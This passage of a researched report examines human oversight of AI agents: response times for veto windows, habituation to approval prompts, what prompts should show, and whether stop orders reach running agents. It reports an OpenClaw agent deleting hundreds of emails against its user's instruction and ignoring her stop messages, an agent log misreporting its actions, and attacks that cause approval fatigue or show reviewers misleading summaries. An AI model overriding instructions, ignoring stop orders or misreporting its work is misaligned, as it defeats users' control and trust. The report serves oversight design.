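Much of that range comes from how much time the drivers had. In one experiment, people who had to brake at a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, people who saw a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they take over. A designer who measures responses to a 10-second countdown therefore can't assume that people will respond as quickly to a 60-second one.

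Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which gives better evidence of cause and effect:

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
| --- | --- |
| A long time limit instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device beforehand | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Doing a visual task with the hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
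| A request with sound instead of only a visual one (five or fewer studies) | 1.41 seconds faster |

The fourth row is a reason to distrust laboratory times. Participants in an experiment know a request is coming and often get several in an hour, whereas a user may go weeks without needing to stop an agent. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the averages leave out drivers who never responded, which makes people look faster than they are.

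Nearly all these experiments used simulators, where a slow response can't hurt anyone. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) calculated an average response time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers. Those drivers were probably company testers who were already watching the road, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly someone absorbed in a game would respond.

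Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, removed the time pressure. They had 26 people drive a simulated motorway at 70 mph and told them to take over only when they felt safe. Each person did this about 12 times while watching the road and about 12 times while reading a magazine. Eriksson (2017), in *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, gives the times in seconds:

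| | Watching the road | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest | 1.98 | 3.18 |
| Median | 4.57 | 6.06 |
| Slowest | 25.75 | 20.99 |

Reading added about a second and a half to the median response time, but the slowest response came from someone who had no other task.

Typical response times are almost no help in predicting the slowest ones, so designers have to measure how slow the slowest users are. In the reading condition, the middle half of the responses fell within a span of 2.39 seconds. A lognormal curve, a common choice for response times, predicts that 99% of people will respond within 12 seconds when fitted to that middle half. It also predicts a response as slow as 21 seconds about once in 100,000 attempts, but one occurred in roughly 300 attempts.

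Eriksson argues that designers should plan for the whole range of drivers instead of the median one. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), he warned that giving drivers seven seconds' notice, a figure from research on emergencies, could make them swerve or brake harshly when there was no emergency.

### Touching the controls and understanding the situation

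A driver can grab the wheel without knowing what is happening on the road. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, measured the two separately. They put 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator. Some drove manually, some watched the automation, and others read or played the video game Tetris on a tablet until the car asked them to take over. These are the times by which 90% of the most distracted drivers had reacted:

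| Reaction | Seconds after the request |
| --- | --- |
| Looked at the road | 3–4 |
| Had hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 |
| Looked at the mirror and the speedometer for the first time | 12–15 |

Some of the drivers must have been driving for several seconds before they checked their speed or the traffic behind them. A driver who glances at the mirror may not understand what is in it. Lu (2019) showed 34 people short clips of traffic and asked them to reconstruct the scene. Their count of the cars stopped improving once the clips lasted 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of the cars' speeds was still improving at 20 seconds.

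A fast response can be a bad sign. The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) tested 97 people at two British universities. They took about 3 to 5 seconds on average to take over driving, and the slowest took 24.4 seconds. At University College London, 88% of the participants who were playing Tetris on a handheld phone took control without fully putting the game away. The researchers concluded that these takeovers were quick partly because people hadn't finished disengaging from the game. After taking over, between 10% and 17% of participants, depending on the site, never reached the speed the road conditions called for.

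These results apply only roughly to agents. Stopping an agent is easier than taking over a car, because the user doesn't have to steer afterwards and a mistaken stop usually does little harm. But a driver looks up at a familiar kind of scene, while a user has to read a command, a list of names or an invoice and compare it with what they asked for. Users may therefore stop an agent sooner than drivers take the wheel, but need longer to work out whether stopping was right.

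### Ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation No. 157 (2020) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway while the driver does something else. When the system reaches its limits, it must request a takeover and keep driving in the meantime. It must also switch off any built-in screen the driver is using for other activities. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a manoeuvre to stop, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure.

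Ten seconds is more than twice the average in the British experiment, but some participants took longer, and the Department for Transport questions whether it is enough. Kuehn and colleagues had earlier given their drivers ten seconds too, and in some cases the simulated car had to stop itself because nobody had taken over.

The regulation can allow for these slow drivers because the car stops if they do nothing. Stopping on a motorway is dangerous, but less so than driving on into a situation the car can't handle. With a veto window, the agent goes ahead if the user does nothing, so a user who needs more than ten seconds to respond to a ten-second window could end up with a deleted database. Claude Code also counts down before deleting a critical folder, but like the car, it stops if the user does nothing.

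### One operator and several aircraft

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) directly compared management by consent with management by exception in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity in the Supervisory Control of Multiple Simulated Unmanned Air Vehicles*. Twelve people each controlled one, two and four simulated uncrewed aircraft searching for targets. They worked manually, under management by consent and under management by exception. The automation's advice was always right for half of the participants and wrong 5% of the time for the other half, and nobody told them which group they were in.

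Participants performed clearly better under consent than under manual control or exception. This supports the consent view and contradicts the idea that asking first always slows people down, since the researchers measured how efficiently participants completed the mission as well as how often they caught bad advice. But each group had only six people, and participants' ratings of their workload, awareness and trust depended on how the conditions combined. The researchers also didn't vary the length of the veto window, so the experiment can't show whether participants under exception would have done as well with more time to veto.

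Four aircraft is a small number compared with the 20 subagents Claude Code can run at once. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel monitor and redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. With 16, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and knew less about what was going on. Cummings and Guerlain suggest that performance drops sharply once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time. The task didn't involve vetoes, but someone with many veto windows open has a similar problem, because each decision takes time that the others need.

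### The response that Boeing assumed

Boeing's 737 MAX had software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) examined how Boeing had assessed this hazard. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement, counter it, and if necessary cut power to the motor driving it. It had tested pilots in a simulator, but the tests reproduced only the movement, not the faulty sensor that would cause it.

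In the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which problem to deal with first, and they didn't respond as Boeing had assumed. The Lion Air captain countered the movement more than 20 times without cutting the power. Like the pilots at Nagoya, he responded physically to a problem he hadn't been able to identify. The Board recommended that when safety assessments assume a prompt and correct response, they account for every alert the pilots might be facing.

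A committee of the US House of Representatives (2020) reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. It also reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012.

An agent's mistake can also set off several alerts at once. If an agent breaks a shop's website, the owner may get an error report, two customer emails and a prompt from another agent in the same minute as the notice that would let them stop the agent. A developer who measures users' response times with only that notice on the screen would repeat Boeing's mistake.

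### Few measurements of people stopping AI agents

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how long people take to interrupt AI agents. Anthropic counted how often Claude Code users interrupt, and Dhanorkar and colleagues asked developers how they notice trouble, but neither measured the time between an agent's wrong action and the user's attempt to stop it. The recent review by Liang and colleagues covers only driving.

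The missing experiment would be fairly simple. While people do their normal work beside an agent, researchers could make the agent propose a wrong action at a known moment and record when the notice appears, when the user first looks at it and when they press stop. They would need to keep the wrong actions rare, because people who expect one every few minutes will respond unusually fast. They would also have to count the people who never respond.

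Until someone publishes such figures, developers have to time their own users. The driving studies are more useful as a guide to doing this than as a source of numbers.

### Setting a veto window

Liang and colleagues propose that an automated car should predict how long the driver will need and add a buffer. They found that longer limits improve takeovers up to a point, after which the extra time doesn't help, and drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. A veto window for an agent needs a similar lower limit, and an upper one set by the task:

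*high percentile of response time + delivery time + halting time ≤ window ≤ longest useful wait*

This rearranges the time budget for a successful interruption, with the window as the deadline. Response time runs from when the notice reaches the user's device until they press stop, and includes noticing, understanding and deciding. The percentile is the share of wrong actions that the designer wants users to be able to stop in time. At the 95th percentile, one objection in 20 comes too late. The longest useful wait is how long the action can be delayed before it is no longer worth taking.

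Designers should time the response as a whole. Adding the 95th-percentile times for noticing, understanding and deciding normally gives a total that is too long, because few people are that slow at all three.

Measurements of response time have to include people who never object. If 12 of 200 testers (6%) let a wrong action through without pressing anything, then giving people time to object, however long, won't catch 95% of the mistakes. The problem in that case is that people aren't examining what they are shown.

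**A user at the screen.** Take the agent that sends 40 emails with the wrong price. Suppose its developer runs 200 trials and finds that half the users press stop within 16 seconds, 95% within 40 seconds and 99% within 90 seconds. As before, the stop order takes 1 second to reach the mail program, and the program takes another 3 seconds to halt.

| Share of users in time | Response | Delivery and halting | Window |
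| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 16 seconds | 4 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 95% | 40 seconds | 4 seconds | 44 seconds |
| 99% | 90 seconds | 4 seconds | 94 seconds |

The last row is uncertain because only two of the 200 responses took longer than 90 seconds. Gmail's longest delay, 30 seconds, would fall between the first two rows.

Almost any email to a customer can wait 94 seconds, and because the agent keeps writing in the meantime, the whole job finishes only 94 seconds late. If each of 40 steps had to wait for the one before, the delays would total more than an hour.

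To choose between 44 and 94 seconds, the developer can compare the added delay with the number of extra mistakes users could stop. If the agent sends 10,000 batches and 100 of them contain a mistake, the longer window lets users stop 99 of those 100 instead of 95. It also delays every batch by another 50 seconds, which adds up to about 139 hours, or 35 hours for each extra mistake stopped. That delay is easier to justify for emails nobody is waiting for than for replies to a customer in a live chat.

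A "hold" button could shorten the window without rushing anyone. The user presses it as soon as something looks odd, which stops the countdown, and can then take as long as they need to read and decide, as they could under consent. The window only has to cover the first reaction, which for the distracted Tetris players took about half as long as checking the mirror and speedometer. If users hold everything and forget about it, the agent will stall.

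**A user with several agents.** The 44-second window assumes that the user can turn to each notice at once. Suppose each agent proposes an action every five minutes on average, at random times, and the user spends 20 seconds on each. For random arrivals and a fixed handling time, queueing theory gives the average wait before the user gets to a notice:

*average wait = u × s ÷ 2(1 − u)*

Here *u* is the share of the user's time that the notices take up and *s* is the 20 seconds.

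| Agents | Share of time taken up | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7% | 0.7 seconds |
| 5 | 33% | 5 seconds |
| 10 | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 14 | 93% | 140 seconds |

Ten agents keep the user busy for close to 70% of the time, the level at which Cummings and Guerlain saw performance fall. With 15, notices arrive as fast as the user can clear them, and the backlog keeps growing. Real waits would be longer, because the user presumably has other work and agents that start together tend to send their notices together. A response window that is long enough when the user supervises one agent may therefore be far too short when they supervise ten, even for the same action.

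When the user is away from the screen, nearly all of the response time passes before they see the notice. Suppose the charity's agent messages the treasurer before each payment. She opens half of these messages within 10 minutes, 75% within an hour and 95% within 10 hours, and then needs 5 minutes to check the invoice. Delivering the message and halting the agent add only a few seconds, so to give her time to respond to 95% of the messages, the agent would have to wait about 10 hours and 5 minutes before each payment.

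That is fine for an invoice due in two weeks, where the charity could easily wait two days and catch nearly every error, but it doesn't work for a hire car at a price that expires in an hour. The longest useful wait for the car is shorter than the response time, so no window satisfies both sides of the inequality. If the designer uses a one-hour window, at least a quarter of the wrong bookings will go through before the treasurer has seen them. The agent should either ask first, which will sometimes mean losing the price, or look for a booking that she can cancel for free.

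The 10-hour figure covers messages sent at any time of day. She probably opens most daytime messages within minutes and takes much longer only with those that arrive at night. If the agent proposes a payment at 10 pm, the window closes at 8:05 the next morning, which is too early if she first looks at her phone at 8:30. For night payments, a window that ends at noon on the next working day would protect her better. Daytime payments could use a much shorter one.

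The host program could instead start the countdown only when she opens the message. She would then need a window of minutes rather than hours, and no payment would go out unless she had opened the message. This is management by consent until she opens the message and management by exception afterwards, so the designer has to be fairly sure that opening a message means reading it.

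## Whether people examine what they are asked to approve

An approval prompt gives users as much time as they need, but it protects them only if they read the request and can recognise a bad one. Supporters of requiring consent expect people to do this when the stakes are high. Critics think most people soon start approving requests without reading them, and an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 strongly supports this view.

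### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They answered permission prompts as they worked in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the ordinary one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with what auto mode, its automated reviewer, did with the same commands.

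| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. With this many testers, chance could plausibly shift the testers' figure by only about two percentage points either way.

Willison pointed out that auto mode still let 11% through. The testers refused only 6 of those 116 requests, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. A person who sees the same requests as the reviewer, and gives them as much attention as these testers did, would catch few that the reviewer misses.

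Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like habituation, in which people pay less attention to a prompt as it repeats. But the drop could partly reflect which testers were still answering, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic's article doesn't state whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point.

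Habituation within the session also can't explain most of the failure, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may have already formed the habit in their own work. Others may not have understood what the commands would do, and showing them fewer prompts would not make each one easier to judge.

### What the experiment leaves open

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A developer who sees a command that would delete their own company's database has a better reason to stop. On the other hand, the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. They didn't know what the study was measuring, and may have assumed it was their speed or their code. It's hard to tell which effect was larger.

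Auto mode's classifier and the testers also had different jobs. The classifier is instructed to look for dangerous actions and does nothing else, while the testers were trying to finish some programming. Developers usually see approval prompts in the testers' situation, but the comparison is a poor guide to how well a colleague would do if their only job for the next ten minutes was to check a release.

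Anthropic was judging its own product, and it published the result in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. The result also depends heavily on which commands were tested. Anthropic's classifier had missed 17% of real oversteps in an earlier test, and Ji and colleagues found that it missed 81% on deliberately ambiguous tasks. A clearly dangerous command favors a reviewer that relies mostly on the text of the command. A person may know that a folder with a dull name holds the only copy of a client's photographs, but they would not know such things about a test environment they had just been given.

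The experiment also counts only dangerous commands, so a tester who refused everything would have scored 100% despite being useless as a reviewer. Anthropic has measured how often auto mode wrongly blocks harmless actions, but it gives no matching figure for the testers.

Most supporters of consent want prompts only for consequential actions, such as payments and deletions. For supporters, the experiment's biggest gap is that it didn't test a program that works this way, because the dangerous command arrived among many routine ones.

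### Approval rates in everyday use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March 2026. This rate alone doesn't show whether users read the prompts, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a developer who reads every one carefully will still approve about 97% of them. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably safe and routine, but suspects that many users approve them by reflex.

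Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object to some of what they are asked to approve. But plans are only loosely comparable to commands. A plan is written in ordinary language, and a user can dislike it for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the order of the steps. A command to install a standard package gives them much less to disagree with. The rejection rate is therefore good evidence that people read plans, but only weak evidence that they would spot a dangerous step.

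Many users have also switched off prompts they found tiresome. Among active terminal users in June 2026, Anthropic found that 5% had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules allowing any code in a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. About 62% had at some point bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

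The 97% figure covers only the requests that users still see, because a command that these rules allow never produces a prompt. Those requests are presumably the more doubtful ones, yet users approve nearly all of them.

The "Don't ask again" option also lets users grant a lasting permission out of momentary impatience. Salerno and colleagues argue that tools shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may only have been tired. A permission that expired at the end of the task would do less damage.

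Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skim, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. One interviewee described an agent that asked to delete the C drive, which normally holds the operating system on a Windows computer. When an agent asks to delete something, this interviewee asks why and, if there is a good reason, deletes it personally.

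Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* asked developers how often they approve seven types of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approve at least one type this way, compared with 67% of the rest, and the difference could easily be chance. Reviewing the code afterwards wouldn't reveal the problem, because a command that reads a password file or deletes a backup may leave no trace in the finished code.

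Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of systems whose failure could physically hurt someone also reported more unexamined approvals for six of the seven types of action. These results are self-reported, and people who follow security news may be more honest about their lapses. Still, the results give little reason to hope that a training course on the risks would fix the problem.

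In an experiment by Yan, summarised by Salerno and colleagues, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. They approved or rejected each action themselves, used an automated reviewer, or relied on rules they had written beforehand, which were meant to let them decide at a calmer moment. The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants had set most of the rules to "ask", so they were still prompted to decide when an action came up, and people explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

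### Pilots who agreed to the wrong thing

Highly trained people make similar mistakes. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict. Either the instruction had incompatible goals, or the aircraft's automation was about to carry out a sound instruction incorrectly.

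The pilots could refuse the automation's proposed actions, but they often failed to detect conflicts and let the actions go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the automation carried out a sound instruction in the wrong way, and were most likely to miss a conflict when it did more than they expected.

Olson explains why extra actions are easy to miss. Pilots of automated aircraft tend to check the readings that would confirm what they expect, instead of scanning everything. On some aircraft, changing the landing runway in the flight computer also deletes the altitude limits stored for the descent, and pilots who don't expect the deletion have no reason to look for it. Similarly, a user who asks an agent to rename a column in a spreadsheet will probably check the column and may not notice that the agent has also rewritten three formulas.

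Olson also describes a simulator study of a system that loaded air traffic instructions directly into the flight computer. Pilots using it were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the one they were flying at. When the aircraft then climbed, some responded late or tried to troubleshoot the autopilot. They had lost track of their current altitude, which they needed to know to judge the request.

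Screen layout can also hide an error. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on why people stop checking automated systems. In a typical experiment, participants steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitors the engines and occasionally misses a fault. People whose only task is to watch the engines catch most of these failures, but people doing all three jobs miss many more. Parasuraman and Manzey found this complacency in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't cure it. A developer who gets an approval prompt in the middle of other work is also dividing their attention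 between tasks.

Prompts also have the disadvantage of always showing the agent's choice first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research on anchoring, in which people agree with a system's decision more readily if they see it before forming their own. A treasurer who reads "Pay £12,000 to Harlow Printing?" might approve the payment even though the invoice is for £1,200. She would probably notice the error if she had to enter the amount from the invoice herself.

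### Prompts that resist habituation

In *Harder to Ignore?*, a study of computer warnings, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2014) had participants respond to the same pop-up repeatedly, then changed the text in one of its fields. With an ordinary pop-up, heavy repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change by about two-thirds. The two designs that resisted this effect both forced people to interact with the changed field before continuing.

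Changing the look of a warning also helps. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance et al., 2018) reports a three-week field experiment in which people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their phones. They heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was much slower when the warnings varied in appearance. In a separate laboratory experiment, attention partly recovered between workdays.

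Before a large deletion, an agent's host program could make the user type the number of records to be deleted. Typing "200" is quick, and a user who expected about 20 has a good chance of noticing the difference. But a user who has to do this 50 times a day will soon look for a way to switch the feature off, so it only suits prompts that appear rarely.

These experiments measured whether people notice a warning or obey it, which is only part of what matters for an approval prompt. People should usually stop when they see a security warning, but they should usually let an agent's request go ahead, so a design that made them refuse more requests of every kind would mainly slow them down.

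### Asking only about rare, serious actions

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 80 are irreversible, in line with Anthropic's 0.8% estimate. Spending 30 seconds on every action would take a user 83 hours, which is impractical. If the agent asked only about the 80, the review would take 40 minutes, and the user could practically read each request with care.

The user would still approve nearly all of the 80 requests, because most irreversible actions are things the user wants, such as sending an email they requested. If two were mistakes, a perfect reviewer would approve 78, or 97.5%, which is about the approval rate in Claude Code today. Rarer prompts are less tiring, but people can still learn from them that the answer is always yes.

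The evidence is mixed. The overnight recovery in the warning experiments and the 39% of plans that users reject suggest that people can pay attention to an occasional request. The main counterexample is the pilots, who often consented to the wrong thing even though they didn't have hundreds of trivial prompts to wear them down and the decisions concerned the path of their own aircraft. Cutting the number of prompts is therefore probably necessary, but users also need requests they can judge.

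Researchers could test this by randomly assigning developers to see a prompt for every command or only for the serious ones, and letting them work on their own projects for several weeks. They would need to count the safe commands that developers refused as well as the dangerous ones they failed to stop.

An attacker could also bring the fatigue back on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks meant to cause approval fatigue. A hostile web page might, for example, lead an agent to ask for 50 harmless permissions before the one the attacker wants. A host program could guard against this by pausing the agent after a sudden run of prompts.

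The poor results for approval prompts count against any design that relies on a distracted person, including management by exception, where the person watches the agent and intervenes only when needed. Someone who approves a dangerous command when it is the only thing on the screen isn't likely to catch the same command as it scrolls past in a log. Watching is arguably harder for a distracted person than answering a prompt.

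### What a prompt has to show

To judge an action, a person needs to know its target, its scope, its effect and whether anyone can reverse it. Many prompts show a command and leave the user to work these out. For the agent that deletes 200 customers, 30 of whom still order by telephone, the difference might look like this:

| | A prompt that shows the command | A prompt that shows the consequences |
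| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | `crm-db-2` | The live customer database |
| Scope | A condition on the date of the last login | 200 customers, 30 of whom have ordered this year |
| Effect | The word `DELETE` | Removes their contact details and order histories |
| Reversibility | Nothing | Staff can restore the records for seven days |

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to support a decision. The paper gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. It concludes that too many such prompts drive users to allow everything.

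Developers who inspect diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, seem to review more closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, they less often approved four types of action, including destructive commands and reading secrets, without close review. The survey can't show that diffs caused the extra care, but diffs give people something definite to check.

The host program should get the facts in an approval prompt from the affected system wherever it can. If the agent supplies them, its mistakes end up in the prompt. If the PocketOS agent did guess that its deletion would affect only staging, a prompt it wrote might have asked Crane to approve removing a test volume, and he might reasonably have agreed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also mentions attacks that show the reviewer a harmless-looking summary.

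Before asking a person to approve a command that changes files, the host could run it in an isolated copy and show them the results. Wu and colleagues did this for an automated reviewer.

The pilots' errors suggest that an approval request should begin with anything the user didn't ask for. If a user wanted to delete inactive customers and the script would also cancel those customers' unpaid invoices, the user is least likely to look for the cancellations.

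A prompt also needs options beyond accept and reject. In one of the studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, some participants wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked permission. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers something similar, according to the *Singapore Consensus*, by letting a developer choose either a simple confirmation or a "return of control", in which the person can change the details of the action or add context before it runs. With the second option, the treasurer could correct £12,000 to £1,200 and send the payment instead of refusing it and explaining the error to the agent.

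### Why a full log doesn't solve the problem

A developer might try to avoid these design problems by showing the user everything. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested this approach with Magentic-UI, a system that lists each step an agent takes in a web browser, with explanations and screenshots. In the first of three small studies, 12 employees of a large technology company used it for several tasks, including working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

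Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated one. Only three of the users noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer. Participants found the record long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point.

The log could also be wrong. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a restaurant's online basket and believed it, but the basket contained two.

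The researchers then tried three shorter displays on 12 people, most of whom had taken part in the first study. Participants had to decide whether the agent's finished answers were correct. When the answer was wrong, they judged it correctly this often:

| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers |
| --- | --- |
| A flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% |
| A written answer linked to its evidence | 52% |
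| A checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% |

Each display came with different tasks, so the exact differences between displays mean little, but the participants' reasons are more revealing. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked sensible. A tidy account of reasonable steps can reassure people about a result they haven't checked. The checklist made participants compare the result with the request and showed them what the agent couldn't find, but it took longer to use.

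In the third study, another display built on these lessons helped 12 participants find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the original display were. A developer who judged the new display only by speed and user satisfaction would have considered it a success.

An agent's written reasoning doesn't reliably fill the gaps. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning.

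People watching an agent live can also miss what it does. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had people supervise agents on websites with manipulative designs, which might include a default setting that costs the customer money. The agent's plan appeared on one side of the screen and its actions on the other. Eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the page changed so quickly. Supervision still improved the results, mostly because participants often ended the task when the agent did something they didn't expect. A person can stop an agent without understanding exactly what has gone wrong, so stopping is a useful option when the agent can safely start again.

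### Mistakes that look like success

People check less when nothing seems to be wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail. In the other two, it contained a silent error, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

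Participants fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the error, compared with 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it. A program therefore shouldn't treat a user's confidence as evidence of review, but a very fast approval is a reasonable cue to ask again.

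Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This fits the idea that reviewers need to understand the work itself, and that practice in using agents doesn't replace that knowledge.

Reviewing finished code differs from approving an action, and the participants had more time and more ways to investigate than an approval prompt usually allows. But an agent's request can be misleading in the same way. For example, the command may be valid and the earlier steps may have succeeded, while the only sign of trouble is a requirement the user mentioned an hour ago.

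Seeing the agent fail made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. When a silent error directly followed a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. Those 11 cases come from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop holds up in larger studies, one correct result may be enough to make people less cautious again after a visible failure.

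## Whether a stop order reaches work already under way

A person who spots a mistake in time can still fail to stop it. Under management by exception, the work has usually started by then, and the stop order may not reach the program doing it.

### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

In February 2026, an AI agent cleared hundreds of emails out of Summer Yue's inbox while she was telling it to stop. Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. Hers ran on a Mac mini, and she was messaging it from her phone.

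According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, OpenClaw was already archiving old mail from some accounts when the director asked it to check another inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same workflow had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

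In posts that Willison (2026) republished, Yue explains that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, compaction replaces the older part with a summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model no longer has it.

Suppose each email takes up 500 tokens and the model can read 200,000 tokens at once. A test inbox of 100 emails uses a quarter of that limit. An inbox of 5,000 emails needs 2.5 million tokens, so the agent has to compact the conversation about a dozen times, and it could lose the instruction each time. Weeks of success on a small inbox are therefore poor evidence that the agent will retain the instruction on a large one.

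Yue's instruction to wait existed only in the conversation. If OpenClaw had required approval for every deletion through a rule in the host program, compaction wouldn't have affected that rule. Anthropic recommends written deny rules in Claude Code for the same reason.

Yue's screenshot shows the agent announcing a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. A later command includes the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue sent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, but the agent kept going. She then ran to the Mac mini. She later told the agent that she couldn't stop it "until I killed all the processes on the host". International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* also quotes this message.

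Yue noticed the problem and decided to act within about a minute of her first message. The failure came in delivering the order or halting the work.

When the user later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. Her question had just repeated the instruction, so the reply doesn't show that the instruction survived compaction.

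### Why the model may never have seen her messages

A chat message to a busy agent may not reach the model straight away. According to OpenClaw's *Command Queue* (2026), dated 3 January, the default mode, `collect`, held new messages until the current run ended and then gave them to the model together. A later copy of *Command Queue* lists the same default. OpenClaw changed it only at the end of April, so it was probably still in place when Yue lost her mail.

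OpenClaw made an exception for messages that it recognised as stop orders. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, in a mirror of the project's code repository, shows the code before and after a change. Before the change, OpenClaw compared the whole message, ignoring capitalisation, with six words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". It also accepted the command `/stop`. One of the developers' automated tests checked that "stop please" would not stop the agent.

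Two days after Yue's post, OpenClaw (2026) released version 2026.2.24 with a much longer list of stop words. The new version also accepts stop words in several other languages and with punctuation at the end.

| Time | Yue's message | Matched the six words | Matches in version 2026.2.24 |
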